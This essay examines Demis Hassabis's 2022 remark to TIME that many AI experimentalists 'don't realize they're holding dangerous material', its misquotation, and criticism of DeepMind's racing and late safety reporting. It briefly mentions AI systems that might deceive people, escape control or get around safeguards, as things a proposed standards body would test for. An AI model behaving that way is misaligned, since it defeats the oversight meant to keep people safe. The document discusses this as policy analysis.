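# Demis Hassabis's remark that many AI builders "don't realize they're holding dangerous material"

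## What Hassabis said to TIME, and when he said it

On 12 January 2023 the American magazine TIME published a profile of Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London. The profile, by Billy Perrigo, is titled *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. Early in the piece, Hassabis compares people who build AI to laboratory scientists: "It's like experimentalists, many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material."

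The remark is easy to misread. Much of the warning around it is in Perrigo's words, and Hassabis gave the interview before ChatGPT's release, though TIME published it after the chatbot had become famous.

Hassabis was 46 when the profile appeared. At 12 he had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age. As a young man he worked on the video game *Theme Park*, ran his own games company, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. By his own account, he had AI in mind throughout. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million. By late 2022, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its program AlphaFold had predicted the three-dimensional structure of nearly every protein known to science, and that line of work later earned Hassabis a share of the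 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His ultimate goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as AI with all the cognitive capabilities humans have.

The laboratory became Google DeepMind when it merged with another Google group in April 2023. Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

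OpenAI, a rival laboratory, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Perrigo and a colleague wrote in TIME's *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (2023) that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, the month of the profile, faster than Instagram or TikTok had.

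### Quotation and paraphrase in the passage

The remark stands near the end of a long paragraph. Before it, Perrigo has described DeepMind's headquarters, AlphaFold and the ambition to build AGI; after it, he turns to Hassabis's teenage years. Within the paragraph he moves back and forth between quotation and summary, once in the middle of a sentence. Of its roughly 200 words, fewer than 60 are Hassabis's. In order of appearance:

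| Point | Hassabis's quoted words | Perrigo's prose |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" | The explanation that this was once a Facebook motto, and an account of what went wrong at Facebook |
| Likeness to Facebook | None | Hassabis sees a similar trend in AI |
| Damage to civilization | "on the cusp" | AI will soon be able to make tools that could do civilization deep damage |
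| Appeal to others | None | He urges his competitors to take more care than before |
| Power of the technology | AI will be "one of the most powerful ever", so "we need to be careful" | None |
| Attention | "Not everybody is thinking about those things" | None |
| The remark | "It's like experimentalists, many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material" | None |
| The public | None | "we are the guinea pigs" |

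The criticism of Facebook is the easiest part to misattribute, because it comes from the reporter, Perrigo, and not from a quote by Hassabis. Hassabis rejects a slogan in nine words. Perrigo then writes that a culture of releasing products first and repairing them later took Facebook to 3 billion users and left it unprepared for disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide on its platform. Hassabis may well have drawn the same parallel in conversation, since Perrigo reports that he sees a similar trend.

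The sentence about civilization matters more because it is the gravest claim in the paragraph, and only three of its words, "on the cusp," are in quotation marks. Those words indicate how near Hassabis thought something was, while Perrigo's summary describes what it was and how bad it could get. The summary is probably fair, but this profile doesn't support quoting Hassabis as having said that AI tools could deeply damage human civilization.

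"Competitors" is Perrigo's word too. Hassabis names no company or group in the quoted sentences. He says "we" need to be careful and "not everybody" is thinking, and either expression could include his own staff, university researchers, hobbyists or the whole industry. Because "competitors" appears two sentences earlier, a general observation about the field starts to look like a complaint about rivals.

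The quotation also leaves it slightly unclear what "those things" refers to, since the sentence before it mentions only "very powerful technologies" and the need for care. Hassabis may have meant the need for care, or he may have just listed particular dangers that Perrigo summarized or cut. "It's like" has no stated subject either. The plain reading is that the people who are not thinking about those things resemble experimentalists who do not know what they are holding, and nothing in the profile points to another. The short version in circulation, that many AI builders "don't realize they're holding dangerous material", relies on that interpretation when it replaces Hassabis's word "experimentalists" with "AI builders".

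Perrigo attributes the next line, about guinea pigs, to Hassabis ("Hassabis points out") but does not quote him. In the quoted remark, a scientist unknowingly holds something hazardous, which endangers the scientist and anyone nearby. The guinea pig line makes members of the public subjects of the experiment rather than bystanders. That is a stronger accusation than the quoted words contain, and a writer who wants to make it should credit it to Perrigo's paraphrase.

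### An interview from before ChatGPT

A reader in January 2023 had good reason to take all this as a comment on ChatGPT, and to infer that ChatGPT had alarmed Hassabis into speaking. Just before the paragraph with the remark, Perrigo lists recent alarms about AI. Researchers building an AI system to design drugs had revealed that it could as easily design deadly chemicals, a model that produced hate speech had gone viral, and policy experts inside AI laboratories were asking what to do about a system that a rogue state might commandeer for hacking. Perrigo then describes ChatGPT's sudden fame in December 2022 and the criticism of its susceptibility to racism and misinformation. A few sentences later, he writes that "in this uncertain climate" Hassabis "agrees to a rare interview". The present tense and the word "Now" in the headline make the interview seem recent.

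*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) dates both the remark and the line about moving fast to Perrigo's interview with Hassabis in November 2022, "just a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT". Perrigo gave this date in the introduction to a later interview, from April 2025, when TIME put Hassabis on its annual list of influential people.

This account rests on Perrigo's recollection alone, two and a half years later, and he offers it to show that Hassabis was early ("Even then"). But Perrigo conducted the interview, and the text of the TIME profile is consistent with his account. The profile names ChatGPT five times, always in Perrigo's own prose. Hassabis never mentions it in the quotes, which would be odd if the interview had taken place in the weeks when ChatGPT dominated the industry's conversation.

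Late in the profile, Perrigo reports that DeepMind was considering a limited release of its own chatbot, Sparrow, some time in 2023. He explains "the delay" by saying that DeepMind wanted to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and then quotes Hassabis: "It's right to be cautious on that front." Some of this passage was reported or written after November, because nobody could have publicly compared Sparrow with ChatGPT before ChatGPT existed, and "delay" makes most sense if a competitor had already launched. Perrigo may have gone back to DeepMind with a follow-up question, or he may have kept a November quotation about citing sources and written a new sentence around it in December or January. The profile doesn't show which. Either way, only the Sparrow passage is in doubt, and the date Perrigo gave for the remark about "dangerous material" still stands.

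Hassabis made the remark in November, before a rival's chatbot had become a popular success, so a skeptic can't attribute his caution to resentment of that success, as they could if he had spoken in January. The profile also suggests that his concern was older. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the company's scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013, told Perrigo that Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's long-term effects on society before anyone had invented it.

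Even at the earlier date, Hassabis could have been thinking of OpenAI, though not of ChatGPT's reception, which came later. OpenAI was already a competitor in November 2022 and was more willing than DeepMind to let the public use its tools. It had released the language model GPT-3 and an image generator, DALL·E 2.

Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), from early March, is a better source for what Hassabis said once ChatGPT was famous. In it, he said that AI developers have to be "bold and responsible" and should use the scientific method to understand their systems before releasing them. The passage that Perrigo quoted from November has the same concern with understanding first, but nothing in it corresponds to the word "bold".

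### How the remark travelled

The first reposts were quick and mostly faithful. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, where Hassabis had once been a visiting scientist, posted an extract from the TIME article dated 12 January, the day the article was published. The extract stops after Hassabis's remark and Perrigo's paraphrase about guinea pigs, so the paraphrase became the closing line.

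Eight days later Will Aldred shared the profile on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The forum's *Demis Hassabis* topic page lists the post with 93 points from readers' votes and no comments. Aldred quoted the paragraph of recent alarms up to the sentence on ChatGPT, marked a cut, and resumed at "in this uncertain climate". He quoted accurately, but the cut put the remark even closer to ChatGPT than it was in Perrigo's profile.

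Someone else soon posted longer extracts on a related forum, sorted by subject. The paragraph containing the remark went under a heading that described it as Hassabis on safety, so Perrigo's sentences about Facebook, competitors and guinea pigs appeared under Hassabis's name. A commenter there wrote that most people in business treat press interviews as an easy way to calm public doubts without doing anything. That is a fair caution about motive, but it has less force against the remark's content, which is a claim about other people's knowledge and could be true whatever Hassabis hoped to gain by making it.

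A third forum post, from the same weeks, used the remark to criticize Google. Its author set the passage beside a New York Times report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was speeding up the approval of AI products after ChatGPT, and complained that Google was accelerating a technology its own subsidiary considered dangerous. Hassabis had spoken of people who don't realize what they're holding, but the post criticized a company that had been told, so its argument needs only the words "dangerous material".

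The most consequential retelling is Perrigo's own. In the 2025 introduction, Perrigo wrote that Hassabis had criticized "a reckless attitude among some in his field", whom he likened to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Perrigo quotes Hassabis's words accurately but drops "many of whom", which came before them in 2023. Hassabis had said that many in a group of experimentalists did not realize the danger, while the 2025 version compares "some" people in the field, all of them, to experimentalists who do not realize it. "Some" could mean only a handful of people, which "many" rules out.

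"Reckless" is the larger change. Lawyers in common-law countries generally call people reckless when they know of a risk and take it anyway. Everyday usage is looser, but the word still judges someone's attitude, whereas Hassabis's quoted sentence describes a lack of knowledge. A technician who mistakes nitroglycerin for water is in great danger, but that mistake alone doesn't make him reckless. The remedies also differ, since people who don't know of a danger can be told about it, while people who know and carry on need some other kind of restraint. Perrigo had access to the whole interview and may have been describing its general tone. But someone who reads only the 2025 version will think Hassabis accused colleagues of recklessness, which he doesn't do in any quotation in either article.

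As of June 2026, the remark was missing from a long list of quotations from industry leaders kept by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The list had three other entries from Hassabis. One is the single-sentence statement of May 2023, which he signed, that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In another, from October 2023, he compares the risks of AI with climate change and asks for a faster response. The third, from February 2025, is closest to the remark because it also concerns what other people think. In it he says that to see nothing to worry about "seems insane", but he is describing people who have considered the danger and dismissed it, while the 2022 remark is about people who haven't noticed it. The 2022 remark mentions neither extinction nor any other specific harm, which makes it weak material for such a list and may be why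 ControlAI left it out.

### What a loose paraphrase changes

In conversation, people are most likely to paraphrase the remark as "AI builders do not know the risks", which is a much stronger claim than the original. One informed builder is enough to refute it, and Hassabis was one, since he was building AI while warning about it. His words "many of whom" allow for him and any number of careful colleagues.

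The opposite mistake is to read "many" as "most". In a field of tens of thousands of people, several thousand who had never thought about the dangers would be many, but still a minority. The remark could therefore be true even if a survey showed that most AI researchers were worried. A survey would count against it only if it showed that hardly anyone was unaware of the dangers.

The paraphrase "Hassabis said AI was on the cusp of devastating civilization" is also wrong, in two ways. It attributes Perrigo's words to Hassabis, and it drops both of Perrigo's qualifications. Perrigo wrote in the TIME profile that AI was on the cusp of *being able* to make certain tools, and that those tools *could* be deeply damaging.

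## Hassabis's case: some builders do not know what they are handling

There is an argument in Hassabis's remark, which comes just after he says that AI will be one of the most powerful technologies ever. People find out what a new technology does by experimenting, and experimenters who don't know that something is dangerous take no precautions with it, however clever or well-meaning they are. A field can therefore do a lot of harm even if nobody in it intends any. The field was also growing, which added people who might not know the danger. TIME observed that computing power was getting cheaper and AI techniques better known, so cutting-edge research no longer needed a rich company behind it.

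Hassabis didn't say what material he had in mind. Radium fits well, because the first scientists to work with it knew it was powerful, and were delighted by that, years before they understood what it did to the body. AI builders in 2022 also knew their systems were powerful.

### Danger, ignorance and exposure

The comparison contains three claims: the material is dangerous, many of the people handling it don't know that, and people outside the laboratory are exposed to it. The third claim appears only in Perrigo's paraphrase about guinea pigs, but without it the remark would be about little more than the safety of the people handling the material.

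Material is dangerous if ordinary handling of it can cause serious harm, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. Hassabis's experimentalists are already holding such material, while in Perrigo's summary, AI is still "on the cusp" of producing the really damaging tools. These descriptions are consistent if the material is changing. AI developers keep replacing their models with stronger ones, so careless habits that do little harm with this year's model could do much more with a later one.

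The claim about ignorance is harder to assess. People can only fail to realize something that is true, so "don't realize" assumes the danger is real. Yet when Perrigo asked in 2025 whether AI systems would tend to deceive people and escape their control, Hassabis answered that "the risks are unknown" and that very smart people were on both sides. If that was also true in 2022, he did not know of an established fact that the others had missed.

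Hassabis's case is stronger if it claims only that the material may well be dangerous. A chemist who finds an unlabeled flask treats it as hazardous until someone has tested the contents, and the careless builders don't realize that nobody has tested theirs. The argument still needs some particular reason for suspicion, or it would stop every new technology. Having heard of AI risk isn't enough to count as realizing that one's own work might be dangerous, because a programmer could read a dozen articles about it and never connect them with the model on their computer.

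The laboratory comparison understates Hassabis's case about exposure. A chemical spill endangers a room, or at worst a neighborhood, but anyone can copy software. In the 2025 interview, he argued that AI systems can spread around the world no matter where people build them, and can affect almost everyone, so he wants international standards for how people design and use them.

The comparison leaves out people who know the material is dangerous and carry on anyway. People do this for money, because a rival will do it if they don't, or because they trust themselves to be more careful than whoever would replace them.

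### What the "dangerous material" could have been

The drug-design system is the best example of Hassabis's point among the recent alarms Perrigo lists before the remark, because its builders had set out to make medicines. Hassabis said in 2025 that inverting the goals of a useful system produces the harmful uses, so that a search for cures becomes a search for toxins.

His own account of drug discovery shows how short that step is. He gave it in April 2026 in an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, transcribed in Versolexis' *the hardest problem ai ever solved with google deepmind ceo*. At Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, an AI system designs a compound and predicts how strongly it will bind to the drug's target protein. Researchers can then check by computer how the compound would attach to the other 20,000 or so proteins in the human body, because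 a compound that sticks to the wrong ones is toxic. They keep modifying it to strengthen the wanted effect and weaken the others, and test only the final candidates in a laboratory. A system that can avoid toxicity must be able to predict it, so someone could reverse that one preference to make the system seek out toxic compounds, and a chemist could work on such a system for years without ever thinking of this.

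The hate-speech model is a poor example of Hassabis's point. Its maker trained it to produce abuse, and so knew what it would do and was at most naive about what would happen once it went viral. The harm is also closer to that of deepfakes and misinformation, which Hassabis told Abram were a small issue compared with the risks from very capable AI.

Ordinary language models lie somewhere in between. DeepMind warned in a 2021 paper, cited by TIME, that in the wrong hands they could speed up disinformation, help governments with censorship and surveillance, and perpetuate stereotypes while seeming objective. Hassabis's own laboratory had therefore described these risks in print by November 2022, and any builder who still didn't know about them hadn't read the paper.

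In the 2025 interview, Hassabis sorted his worries into two "buckets": bad actors, from individuals to rogue nations, could repurpose AI for harm, and people could lose control of increasingly autonomous systems. None of the examples in the 2023 profile involves an AI system escaping its makers' control, but Perrigo chose those examples, so they are weak evidence of what Hassabis had in mind.

The laboratory comparison doesn't quite fit either worry. With misuse, someone the builder never imagined does the damage knowingly. With loss of control, the builder doesn't know how the system will behave, as an experimentalist might not know how a chemical will react, but chemicals don't plan. Hassabis wants safeguards that a highly capable, self-improving system could not move, which chemists have not needed for their materials. The worries also overlap. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI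 race's hazards* (2025), he predicted that developers would build powerful agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, because these are more useful, and that the same agents would be more powerful "in the wrong hands, too".

### Whom he meant

The profile doesn't name the builders Hassabis meant. It comes closest in a passage about DeepMind research on training models more efficiently. Hassabis said the laboratory's ethics board had discussed whether publishing the research might help "less scrupulous firms" (Perrigo's phrase) release more powerful systems without firm safeguards. He evidently had other companies in mind, but the passage is about firms with fewer scruples, not firms that don't understand the danger.

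Hassabis complains more fully in Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Here he names Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2023. Hassabis says LeCun claims there is nothing to see, and he calls that "pretty crazy given the uncertainties". He also criticizes "all these other people in the Valley" who had been talking about crypto not long before. He says people who move from crypto to AI within a year are obviously not deep into what is happening, and that some of them "have no idea" and see AI as one more crypto moneymaking scheme "with a bit extra". He likens the mood to a gold rush and calls it vulgar, because he thinks the technology deserves reverence.

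The passage doesn't prove that Hassabis had the same people in mind when he made the 2022 remark. He was explaining to Mallaby why he had signed the Statement on AI Risk, which dates from May 2023, so he was speaking at least six months after the interview with Perrigo. LeCun doesn't fit the earlier description, because he shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for work on the methods behind modern AI, and he had considered the argument that AI is dangerous and rejected it. The crypto converts do fit "don't realize", but many of them arrived after ChatGPT had made AI fashionable, and "experimentalists" is an odd word for people chasing money.

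The book does establish that Hassabis later held much the same opinion of part of the field and blamed the ignorance on inexperience. He says he can judge the risk because he has lived with AI for decades. That argument holds against people who moved into AI from crypto, but not against LeCun, who has been in the field longer than Hassabis.

His later interviews also show that he worries about more than outsiders and amateurs. He has often warned about open models, which anyone can download and alter. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he stressed that danger would also come from the major laboratories' own, more powerful systems.

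### Why he signed the Statement on AI Risk

The one-sentence extinction warning on ControlAI's list is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The center, an American nonprofit, wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to publicize how many experts shared them. Hassabis signed alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of the rival laboratory Anthropic, and AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

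He told Mallaby that he had thought "long and hard" about it and would have liked an extra sentence on AI's benefits. He signed because he thought it important for credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He said nobody knew how likely a catastrophe was or when one might come, but the probability wasn't zero. He also wanted people to have a response if anyone said that LeCun saw no need for a debate about safety. They could now answer that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis did see a need, and he thought a conversation with governments would require that answer.

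In his reply to LeCun, Hassabis agrees that a safe way to build AI may exist, but says nobody yet knows what it is. He also asks what would stop "half the world" from building AI the wrong way even if LeCun found the safe one. His second point is better, because when a technology spreads this easily, one careful builder can't protect anyone from the careless ones. This is why "many of whom" matters so much in the 2022 remark.

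The statement was well suited to informing people who were unaware of the danger, because it was short and the people behind it were hard to dismiss. But it contained no specific request for action. The signatures also leave no doubt that, by May 2023 at the latest, the heads of three leading laboratories knew they might be handling dangerous material.

### Testing first, and a longer stay in the laboratory

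If builders don't know what their AI systems can do, the obvious remedy is to find out before releasing them, and Hassabis has consistently said so. In March 2023 he told Axios that developers could put protections "in place beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact". Two years later he told Perrigo that researchers should measure and address the risk ahead of time, because waiting until "after the fact" could be extremely risky with a technology this powerful.

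He would also have preferred a much slower schedule. "If I'd had my way", he told The Guardian in 2025, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, according to the extract in Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*. When Abram read the line back to him in 2026, he said he had wanted the best scientists to work together, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to understand each step toward AGI before taking the next. That might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, the public would have had the benefits of single-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, and perhaps cures for cancer or new sources of energy.

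It didn't happen, he said, because language turned out to be easier than even the optimists had expected. He and his colleagues had thought they might need up to three more breakthroughs. The leading laboratories were all playing with language models, and then OpenAI scaled one up and released it. Hassabis said OpenAI had no idea ChatGPT would be so popular, and "none of us did". He explained that people who build a system are so close to its flaws that they don't realize others will find it useful anyway.

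A few weeks after Hassabis complained in 2022 that many AI builders didn't realize they were holding dangerous material, one of them released a chatbot. Nobody in the leading laboratories, including Hassabis, had foreseen how much the public would want it, which was a misjudgment of demand rather than danger. But that demand set off what he calls a "ferocious" commercial race, which is now a large part of the danger he describes.

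The comparison leaves out builders who know the material is dangerous. In a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, Hassabis said that the leaders of all the top laboratories worry about these risks and that nobody wants a catastrophe. He said they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting even though all of them would be better off cooperating. A laboratory that spends longer making a system safe loses ground to one that simply releases it. Another warning won't help these leaders much, because each needs some assurance that the others will slow down too.

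Hassabis also sees benefits in the faster path. He told Abram that it speeds up progress and lets the public use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, which gives society time to adjust in steps. He added that developers can't fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it, however good their own testing is. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about guinea pigs. If he is right, some of the danger will appear only once the public is exposed to it, and keeping systems in the laboratory longer would reduce developers' ignorance without ending it.

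By July 2026, Hassabis had proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would pay for most of it. At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. Examiners would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis wants this because he thinks people can solve the technical problems only if they have "the time and space" to do it, and that at present they don't.

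An outside test works whether or not the builder knows the danger. But the plan would exempt every model below the frontier, and Hassabis gives startups and universities as examples. Many of the experimentalists he complained about in 2022 probably work in such places. The exemption is reasonable because the worst dangers should appear first in the strongest models. However, he told Axios that same month that today's hacking abilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open models within 18 months. The standards body would also keep updating the benchmarks that define the frontier. If it raised them as fast as the best models improved, a small laboratory could soon be working with an untested model as dangerous as the ones that worry him now.

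## The objections: his own laboratory was racing, and the danger was overstated

The obvious objection is that DeepMind was handling the same dangerous material as everyone else, and in a hurry. Hassabis could still be right that his colleagues didn't understand the danger, even if he was doing exactly what they did. But his wider case assumes that builders who know about a danger will take precautions against it, so we would expect DeepMind to have taken more precautions than the laboratories he was worried about.

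### Chinchilla and Sparrow

Perrigo himself wrote in the TIME profile that, despite Hassabis's calls to slow down, DeepMind seemed "not immune from the competitive pressures". His main evidence was research called Chinchilla.

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. The computing power needed for training rises with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model learns from. With the same computing power, a model twice as large can therefore learn from only half as much text. DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Developers had been enlarging their models without giving them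 more text.

To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla learned from four times as much text as Gopher, and it beat both Gopher and a rival model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two.

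Any firm that read the paper could use the chips it already had to build a better model that was also smaller and cheaper to run. DeepMind's ethics board had discussed the risk of helping careless firms this way, but DeepMind published the paper anyway. One reason, Hassabis told Perrigo, was that "we weren't the only people to know".

That is a fair point about the other leading laboratories, but much weaker about everyone else. If a few rich companies already knew, they learned little from publication, while less scrupulous firms learned a lot. Any laboratory could also make the same argument about almost any result, so as a rule it would restrain nobody. Hassabis seems to have been uneasy about it, because he went on to suggest that the industry might soon have to stop publishing so openly. He blamed "freeloaders", including nation states, who read the research and contribute nothing. Secrecy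 would keep dangerous results from careless firms, but it would also keep valuable ones from competitors, and an outsider couldn't tell which was the motive.

Sparrow, the chatbot DeepMind was thinking of releasing, is weaker evidence of racing. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) described it two months before ChatGPT came out. Sparrow could search Google and base its answer on extracts from the results, which users could see as supporting evidence. Testing such a chatbot on a limited group is roughly what a careful laboratory would do.

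The caution didn't last long. By February 2023 DeepMind was working on a competitor to ChatGPT, Hassabis told Fulterer (2023) in the interview *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*. After the merger that April, the combined laboratory built Gemini, the family of models Google used to compete with OpenAI. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the AI race had pushed DeepMind, after years of autonomy, into a central product role at Google, which had reorganized its leadership to turn research into products faster.

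### The military pledge and trust inside Google

When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he turned down a bigger offer from Facebook, partly because Google accepted his ethical red lines. One was that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. Perrigo wrote that by April 2025 this pledge was "no more" and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. Earlier that year, Google had also removed the weapons exclusion from its AI Principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. Google (2026) describes the change as an update to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

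Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He said the world had become much more dangerous and it was no longer clear that democratic values would win out. Open models had also put capable AI within everyone's reach, so he wanted DeepMind to focus on work it was unusually good at, such as cyber defense and biosecurity. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

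Most of this argument is serious, and someone who opposed military AI in 2014 could reasonably have changed their mind by 2025. The claim that nothing changed is much harder to accept, because Google replaced a ban with a judgment call. A promise never to do something is useful because it still holds when the person who made it would rather weigh the pros and cons.

Hassabis's deeper reply concerns how to keep AI safe inside a large company. He first tried formal structures. Mallaby told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Google at first agreed to an independent oversight board. Its first meeting, in 2015, was a disaster. Elon Musk chaired it and soon backed a rival, OpenAI. Three years of secret negotiations over a new structure also failed, because Google wouldn't give outsiders a say over its technology.

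In Mallaby's biography, Hassabis says he learned from this that "safety isn't about governance structures". He thought a board probably wouldn't do the right thing "when it came to the crunch", and a charter written years ahead would set the wrong limits. Asking for such guarantees also showed Google that he didn't trust it. So he decided to earn trust instead, and to be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

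He has a point about boards. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. But if a board with legal powers gives way under pressure, an executive who has only goodwill to rely on is likely to give way sooner.

A hard case came in 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal, has written that he messaged Hassabis in a last attempt to get limits on it. By Turner's account, Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who let his proposal stall until Google had signed. Turner is one party to a dispute, and Hassabis may have argued against the deal in private. Outsiders can't check whether he did, and if so, he failed to stop it. A lab can also lose this sort of influence when the person who has it changes jobs, as Hassabis did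 that August.

Hassabis may partly agree with his critics. TBPN Digest's podcast summary *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) reports that he told Mallaby he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because the race with China makes it so hard to slow down alone. The wording is secondhand, but he concedes more here than he did in either TIME interview.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

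In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Less than six weeks later, on 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without publishing details of its safety tests.

At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, according to Fortune (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other companies promised to report their models' risks publicly and to explain what part outsiders, such as government institutes, had played in testing.

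TIME reported that Google published a model card 22 days after the release. Google usually describes its safety tests in these documents, but this one had only a brief section on safety. A 17-page update followed on 28 April. Google's testers had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. Yet days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

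On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Hassabis from British parliamentarians. TIME counted 60 signatories, while PauseAI's page, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), lists 63. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say which outsiders test each model and when. One of them, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, directed the guinea pig complaint from the 2023 profile at Hassabis. He told TIME that companies shouldn't "involve the public in experimentation", and compared this to a carmaker asking people for feedback when the brakes don't work.

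A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google also named three private testers. But it said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

This answers part of the charge. Google says it tested the model first, and the April report described no dangerous abilities. The Seoul promise to involve independent testers before deployment applied only "as appropriate", which gives companies wide discretion. The promise to disclose any government role allowed much less discretion, and PauseAI argued in a background paper that Google had plainly broken it by not answering reporters who asked. Google took five months to give TIME a clear answer.

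Other companies did no better. xAI had published no safety report for its model Grok 4, and OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool was also 22 days late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. PauseAI's British director said his group had singled out Google because DeepMind was nearby. This defends Google reasonably well against unfair treatment, but it does little to defend Hassabis, who wanted DeepMind to set an example to a field obsessed with speed.

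### The pause he refused and the watchdog he proposed

In March 2023 thousands of people signed the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hassabis refused to sign. In Mallaby's biography he argues that a pause by the signatories alone would have been useless, because the whole world, including China, had to stop, and nobody could have monitored it. He also thinks a pause could have made things worse. Chips and data centers would have kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, he says, and by the end a teenage prodigy in a garage might own the computing power of a data center. He calls today's race "insane" but says it at least has only a few leaders, who all know each other.

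The question about monitoring is a good one, and the letter had no real answer to it. The rest is less convincing. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. The pause they asked for was six months, much less than the ten years the prodigy in the garage needs. Still, people could refuse to sign without being complacent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, refused because he wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether.

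The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would supply some of what he said was missing, since it could test models from every laboratory and coordinate a slowdown. He modeled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American brokers under a federal regulator. Most of its board members would be independent, and its rules would cover Chinese and open models as well as American ones. Axios reported that he hoped it would be working before the end of the year. The body could keep a Chinese model off the American market, but it couldn't stop anyone in China from training one.

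Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, was glad that Hassabis had called this a pivotal moment. But he was disappointed that the proposed body would judge whether models are dangerous with "no plan for what to do once they are". He also complained that Hassabis wrote that "experts disagree" without saying what they disagree about. Soares thinks they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5%, or 50% and more.

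Soares is a little unfair about the missing plan, because the proposal does deal with dangerous products. Once the tests became compulsory, a model that failed couldn't be sold in the United States. But he is right about dangerous models that stay inside a laboratory. A company could keep one unreleased and use it to develop something stronger, and nothing in the proposal clearly covers that. Hassabis also doesn't explain how the body would make an unwilling company slow down.

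His call for an outside authority is his best reply to the charge of racing, because it doesn't depend on anyone trusting Google. But he also concedes most of the charge by making it. He wants an outside authority because the companies, his own included, haven't held back by themselves. And Google could have begun without a new institution, by giving the UK AI Security Institute Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 days before the release.

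Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, puts less weight on such tests. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that safety advocates should stop pursuing commitments and pre-deployment evaluations and put more effort into expert oversight and practical research. If he is right, the late report on Gemini mattered less than the parliamentarians thought, but much of what Hassabis proposed seven months later would also matter less.

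### LeCun's case against the alarm

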